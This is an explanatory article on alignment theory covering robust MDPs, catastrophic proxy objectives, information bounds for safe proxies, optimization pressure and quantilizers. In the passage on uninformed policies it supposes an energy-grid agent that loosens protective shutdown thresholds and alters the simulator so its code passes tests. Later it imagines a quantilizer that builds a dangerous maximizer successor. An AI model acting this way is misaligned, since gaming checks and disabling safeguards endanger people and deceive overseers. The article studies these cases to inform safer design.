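Assuming that all the probabilities are unrelated makes a problem easier to solve, but it can be too pessimistic. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, say that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better policies, for example when the designer estimates the set from data. For several common types of s-rectangular problem, their algorithms are orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial software, and often need only a logarithmic factor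 more computation than an ordinary MDP. For sets with no such structure, even calculating the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for all of them.

### Learning from earlier decisions

An agent that makes the same decision many times may learn what it didn't know at first. Suppose the shuttle always takes the same road, but the traveller doesn't know which. With λ = 0.9, tossing a coin every evening is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 5. A traveller who tosses a coin only on the first evening then knows which road to use, and can expect 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Grand-Clément uses a problem of this form to show that the best robust policy may have to depend on history.

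This set isn't convex, because it contains only the probabilities 0 and 1. If the shuttle's probability of taking the left road could be anything in between, it could be one half every evening. Past evenings would then be no help in predicting the next one, and no policy could guarantee more than 5.

Learning is also impossible if the agent never observes what it is uncertain about, and an agent with a misspecified proxy may never observe the true objective. Grand-Clément covers this case by keeping the transition probabilities known and making the rewards uncertain. Suppose a guest likes either fish or pasta, with each dinner worth 1 or 0, and never says which. Always booking the same dish guarantees 0, while tossing a coin every evening guarantees an expected total of 5. Strict alternation guarantees slightly less, 4.74, because the first dinner counts most and may be the wrong dish. A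 less regular fixed schedule could match the coin, but the app would have to keep track of the date.

A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each situation, with weights that depend only on how often the policy reaches that situation and what it does there. Grand-Clément uses this to prove that when only the rewards are uncertain, some policy that depends only on the current situation has the best guarantee, even if the unknown rewards in different situations are linked. Kosoy's hidden costs are linked because their average is limited, so a high cost in one situation restricts how high the others can be.

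## Do the guarantees hold as the agent becomes more capable?

The k/q limit on a quantilizer's average hidden cost doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. A maximizer has no such limit, and it tends to become more dangerous as it gets better at finding and carrying out plans. But greater capability can make the quantilizer's assumptions less likely to hold, because people will want a capable agent to do things that hardly anyone has ever done.

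### How one wrong score can be enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose optimizing power grows without limit, until it almost always reaches the states with the highest proxy scores. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if this pushes the true value to its lowest possible level.

In one example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The true value is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy that scores the first three states correctly but gives the crash a 1 is catastrophic, because an agent that maximizes it will choose the crash. With 20 switches, there would be more than a million states, and a single wrong score could still cause a crash. In a version with continuous states, Cross and colleagues prove that a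 catastrophic proxy exists no matter how small and rare its errors are required to be, because a very narrow spike in its score at the worst state is enough.

This can happen even when the agent's objective includes everything that matters. Suppose a restaurant's purchasing agent has a proxy objective that increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The proxy can still be highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

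These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest quantilizers as one possible response. In the junction with 20 switches, an agent that draws uniformly at random from the top 1% of all settings would pick the one falsely scored crash about once in 10,000 draws.

### Two kinds of ignorance

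*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) works out how much a designer would have to tell a capable agent about the true objective to make the agent safe on average. In the paper's model, the true objective gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, regardless of how the agent brought it about. The designer must choose the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns which policies lead to which outcomes and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy score.

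Here, the measure of what the agent knows is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. An *uninformed policy* has zero mutual information with the environment and the true objective. An example is an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot, which will probably fall over and not get up. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the highest expected true value that any uninformed policy can achieve.

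An *uninformed reward function* also has zero mutual information with the environment and the true objective, but the agent that maximizes it knows the environment well. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true value an agent can reach by maximizing an uninformed reward function, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true value in that case.

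Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true value is below a safety threshold V†, which can lie anywhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. They focus on settings where V₀ is far above V̄, so an agent with no skills is much safer than a skilled agent with an arbitrary goal.

The uninformed policy is safe because causing a disaster usually takes some competence. For example, an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid could do little damage by typing at random. A skilled agent trying to reduce outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there would be too many others to list in advance. The uninformed policy's safety doesn't come from its randomness, since V₀ is an average under a single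 prior and a fixed policy therefore does as well as any lottery, as in the earlier Bayesian proof.

The three researchers have since become dissatisfied with using an arbitrary goal as the reference point, because its value depends on what an agent pursuing such a goal would achieve. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead compares performance with two other values. The *baseline value* is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a very simple sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want, such as random arrangements of blocks in Minecraft. Performance is *η-catastrophic* if it falls below the baseline by at least a fraction η of the difference between the two values. In the paper's grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance at or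 below 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that breaks a vase falls below the baseline, but by far too little to count as a catastrophe.

### How much a safe proxy must contain

The main theorem in Marklund and colleagues' paper on consequentialist objectives gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the true objective and a safe proxy. Let p be the *attainability* of the easiest outcome to attain, meaning the probability that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the possible environments. If the agent's expected true value is at least V†, then

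information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, b), where b = V̄ + σ̄/2

and

D(v, b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂[(1 − v)/(1 − b)].

D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability b. The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. It also assumes that the true objective is independent of what is attainable.

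A toy case shows where the formula comes from. Every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Nature sorts the outcomes at random into 1/p lists and then picks one list, and only the outcomes on that list are attainable. We can think of each list as the plans available in one city, and suppose that the designer must write the proxy before learning which of a million cities the traveller will visit. The argument then goes as follows:

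1. In the city the traveller visits, the agent takes the plan with the highest proxy score. Its expected true value is therefore the share of cities in which the top-scoring plan is safe.
2. If the proxy contains no information, the top-scoring plan in each city is safe with probability b, the share of all plans that are safe.
3. Raising this probability from b to v in one city takes at least D(v, b) bits of information about that city's plans.
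4. Knowing which plans are safe in one city doesn't help in any other, so the designer has to supply this information separately for all 1/p cities.
5. The designer can't save information by doing well in some cities and badly in others, because D is a convex function of v.

Suppose that the safety threshold is 0.5 and b is 0.01. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

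Identifying one safe plan among a hundred takes about 6.6 bits, so identifying one in half the cities would take an average of 3.3 bits per city. The theoretical minimum is lower because the designer doesn't care which half of the cities are safe. With an attainability of one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits.

| Highest attainability | Information needed if b = 0.01 | Information needed if b is one in a million |
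|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | 9,000 bits |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 9 million bits |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 9 billion bits |

The requirement grows in proportion to 1/p, so making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies it by a thousand. It grows only with the logarithm of 1/b, so making safe outcomes ten thousand times rarer multiplies it by less than four.

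The 2.3 million bits aren't an obstacle by themselves, since they fit in about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel stored as plain text. A designer who taught the proxy only by choosing between pairs of outcomes would need at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice supplies at most one bit. But a reward model usually starts from a language model that has already learned from far more than 290 kilobytes of text. The bound is only a minimum, so a proxy given this much information may still be unsafe.

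Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. For the software agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that one such record might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of records as a contingency plan. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if we count every possible string of data as an outcome, since almost all strings are noise. But then it matters a great deal whether the designer has to deal with the strings one by one.

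### Are the values of outcomes independent?

Under the toy case's independence assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. But human preferences about different outcomes are related. Someone who doesn't want food poisoning at the Anchor doesn't want it at the Bistro either, so a short instruction like "don't poison anybody" can cover an enormous number of outcomes, which no such instruction can do in the toy case.

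Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes. Outcomes in the same group have the same true value, and values in different groups are still independent. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the highest attainability of any group, where a group's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring about at least one of its outcomes.

They argue that grouping might not help much. If each policy leads to one certain outcome, and the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to attain than one of its members, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits.

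The result is very different if the outcomes in a group are attainable independently of one another. Suppose each has a one in a million chance of being attainable:

| Outcomes in each group | Chance that the group is attainable | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 1 million | 63% | 3.7 bits |

Many of the groups people care about seem closer to the last row. There are many ways for the lights to stay on next week, and a capable agent could almost certainly find one. The theorem then requires hardly any information, but a few bits wouldn't necessarily make the agent safe. Real values probably fall between the two cases, with broad rules that cover most outcomes and exceptions that are hard to foresee. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

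The other important restriction is that the designer must fix the proxy in advance. In the toy case, the designer must prepare for a million cities even though the traveller visits only one. A designer who could wait until the agent knew which city it was in would need only about seven bits to specify a safe plan there. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest letting the agent keep learning about preferences by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and getting feedback on its actions. But the designer must then be able to judge the plans the agent asks about, which may be difficult if the agent is much more capable.

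The theorem also applies only to agents that maximize a proxy. Developers usually stop training a language model early and then deploy it with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model doesn't explicitly maximize anything once deployed, though some people worry that it may behave as if it did.

### Some limited pressure helps

If the designer can't supply enough information, the alternative is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. Marklund and colleagues prove a result about this that they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Let P₀ be the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. The agent picks its distribution P over policies to achieve

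max over P of λ × (expected proxy score) − KL(P‖P₀),

where λ is the *optimization pressure*. This is the same kind of penalty that keeps a trained language model close to its reference policy. At λ = 0, the agent has the contemporary value V₀.

The theorem shows that for any K > 0, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information and a λ > 0 that together give the agent an expected true value above V₀. The only condition is that the uninformed policies tied for the highest expected value must have some chance of differing in true value.

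The proof constructs a suitable proxy by multiplying the true objective by a small number η and adding independent noise. Making η smaller reduces the information in the proxy as far as we like. As λ starts to rise from zero, the expected true value increases at a rate of

η × (average variance of true value among the best uninformed policies).

This rate is positive if the policies can differ, so a small enough amount of pressure must help.

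For example, suppose there are 1,000 policies, each leading to a different outcome, and each outcome is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance is about 0.25 and V₀ is 0.5. With η = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, the proxy contains less than 0.02 bits of information about all 1,000 outcomes together. The expected true value still rises at first, by about 0.0025 per unit of λ.

This is an existence proof. It doesn't show how to find λ or guarantee a minimum improvement, and it doesn't establish that a designer's actual proxy will work at any λ. The proof constructs its proxy from the true objective, so a designer couldn't build one the same way. If a proxy tends to give higher scores to the worse uninformed policies, even slight optimization pressure does harm.

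Taylor's theorem gives a rule for choosing q, but only if the designer already has a limit on k. Goldilocks' Law suggests that a useful level of optimization can exist even when a proxy contains very little information. The quantilizer proof quantifies the risk at a given level of optimization, if the base distribution is trustworthy.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with short plans?

One objection to quantilizers is that they closely resemble maximizers limited to short plans, since a q-quantilizer gets about as high a proxy score as a maximizer whose plan can be at most log₂(1/q) bits long. That limit is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million. Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary text, but it may be enough to identify a dangerous computer program. By this argument, if limiting the length of an AI system's output wouldn't make it safe, quantilizing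 won't either.

First, suppose the base distribution favours short plans, so that every n-bit plan has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, up to a constant factor. The best n-bit plan is then probable enough to fill the top fraction q = 2⁻ⁿ by itself, and only better plans can displace it, so a quantilizer with that q scores at least as well as that plan.

Second, a maximizer can use a pseudo-random number generator to produce a fixed, numbered list of draws from the base distribution. If q is one in a million, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of the first five million draws is in the top q fraction. The maximizer can specify that draw by its position in the list, which takes at most 23 bits. The instructions that produce the list add a constant number of bits.

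The argument is correct that a tiny q doesn't make an agent modest, since selecting from the top millionth of all plans is a lot of optimization. A quantilizer resembles a slightly better version of an ordinary person at q = 0.1, not at q = 0.000001. But the argument relies on a comparison of proxy scores, while Taylor's guarantee is about hidden costs.

Suppose the position on the list leads to a plan with a probability of one in a trillion under the base distribution. The short-plan maximizer always takes this plan, so its density ratio is a trillion, and the limit on its average hidden cost is a trillion times k. The quantilizer's limit is only a million times k. Both can have the same proxy score, but the maximizer's one plan could be the one with all the hidden cost.

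The two agents become more alike if the maximizer makes fresh random draws each time instead of using a fixed list. It is then doing best-of-n, and with 20 bits it can choose from about a million draws, which limits its average hidden cost to about a million times k. The guarantee therefore comes from drawing plans from a trusted distribution after the hidden costs are settled, not from the number of bits needed to name the chosen plan. The objection also uses a base distribution of arbitrary programs, and there is no known reason to think k is small for those.

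Even with a trusted distribution, a limit of a million times k may not be very reassuring. With k = 0.005, as in the city of a thousand restaurants, the limit would be 5,000. The objection therefore does not show that quantilizers are no different from maximizers, but it does show that they give little protection when q is very small.

### Tasks that people almost never accomplish

A designer may still need a very small q. Marklund and colleagues point out that much of the promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing a cancer. If people almost never succeed at a task, successful actions are also very rare in the base distribution.

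Let s be the probability that an action from the base distribution accomplishes the task. A q-quantilizer can multiply this by at most 1/q, so its chance of success is at most s/q. To succeed at least half the time, it needs

q ≤ 2s, so the limit on its average hidden cost is at least k/(2s).

| How often people succeed | Largest q that allows even odds of success | Limit on average hidden cost |
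|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 5k |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 500k |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 million | 500 million × k |

In the last row, keeping the limit at 0.1 requires k to be at most 2 in 10 billion. Establishing that k is this small with 95% confidence would take about 15 billion checks without finding any hidden cost, even if no single action could have a hidden cost above 1.

Changing the sampling method doesn't avoid the problem. If a task has a base success rate of one in a billion, any policy that succeeds half the time must make some action at least 500 million times as likely as the base distribution does, and Taylor's assumption allows all the hidden cost to be on that action. A better guarantee requires more information about where the hidden costs are.

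One possible reply is to divide the task into steps that people can manage. Suppose there are ten steps, and people succeed at each with an independent probability of 1/8. They complete all ten about once in a billion attempts. If the proxy can recognize success at each step, an agent that uses q = 1/8 for every step completes the task every time. As with any series of separate draws, the total hidden cost is guaranteed to stay within eight times the human level only if the costs of the steps add up. If harm can come from a combination of steps, the limit rises to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times the human level.

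The designer could also use a better base distribution. If experts with good tools succeed once in a thousand attempts, the agent can use a q of 0.002, which is a large improvement. But the designer then needs a separate estimate of k for the experts, since better tools may also let them do more harm.

### When the base distribution is learned

A quantilizer that relies on a model trained to imitate people is most vulnerable to the model's errors when q is small, as it must be for rare tasks. Suppose people accomplish a task once in a billion attempts, and their imitator gives a total probability of one in a million to actions no person would take. If 1% of these errors score as well as a real success, they are ten times as common as real successes in the imitator's output. A quantilizer with a q small enough to have a good chance of succeeding could then draw an error about ten times out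 of eleven.

A more accurate imitator would reduce the problem, but in this example its errors would have to become at least ten times rarer to be only as common as real successes. The pessimistic imitator from the work on KL penalties would remove most errors by not taking an action if even one plausible model of the person rules it out. It would probably also remove many real successes, because there are so few examples of them that plausible models are likely to disagree. The agent would then often have to ask a person for help with the task the person couldn't do.

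### Would a quantilizer build another quantilizer?

A capable agent may write programs that make their own decisions, or design the system that replaces it. Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem *robust delegation*. The first agent has the power to decide what to build, but its successor may be much more intelligent. They also warn about agents built for a subgoal. For instance, an agent built only to make money may propose plans that look profitable and harmless but destroy a great deal to make even more money.

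A quantilizer applies its rule to its own choice of actions and has no evident reason to build agents that follow the same rule. Suppose two plans are equally common in the base distribution, one to build a quantilizer and the other to build a maximizer. If the maximizer would get a higher proxy score, the plan to build it ranks higher, and a small enough q may leave only that plan to choose from. The quantilizer would then build a maximizer while still following its own rule.

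The guarantee does cover this case if the agent chooses a whole plan in a single draw and k includes everything that follows from the plan, because the harm done by a successor is then part of the hidden cost of building it. If people build a dangerous maximizer in one plan out of 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one draw out of 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 could do so every time, but its average hidden cost would still be at most 10,000 times k. k is not small if building such a successor is both common in the base distribution and disastrous.

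An agent that imitates people may not have the option of directly rewriting its own decision rule, since people can't edit themselves this way. But people do write and run programs, so the base distribution could easily include building a separate successor.

The harder problem is that k can change as technology improves, even if people behave the same way. Suppose that in one plan out of 1,000, people start an automated search program and leave it running until the score stops improving. With a weak program, the hidden cost might be 0.1, which adds 0.0001 to k. With a program powerful enough to cause a hidden cost of 1,000, the same habit adds 1. Starting the program would nearly always have been harmless in the past, so a designer who estimated k from records of past behaviour would underestimate this part of the risk by a factor of 10,000.
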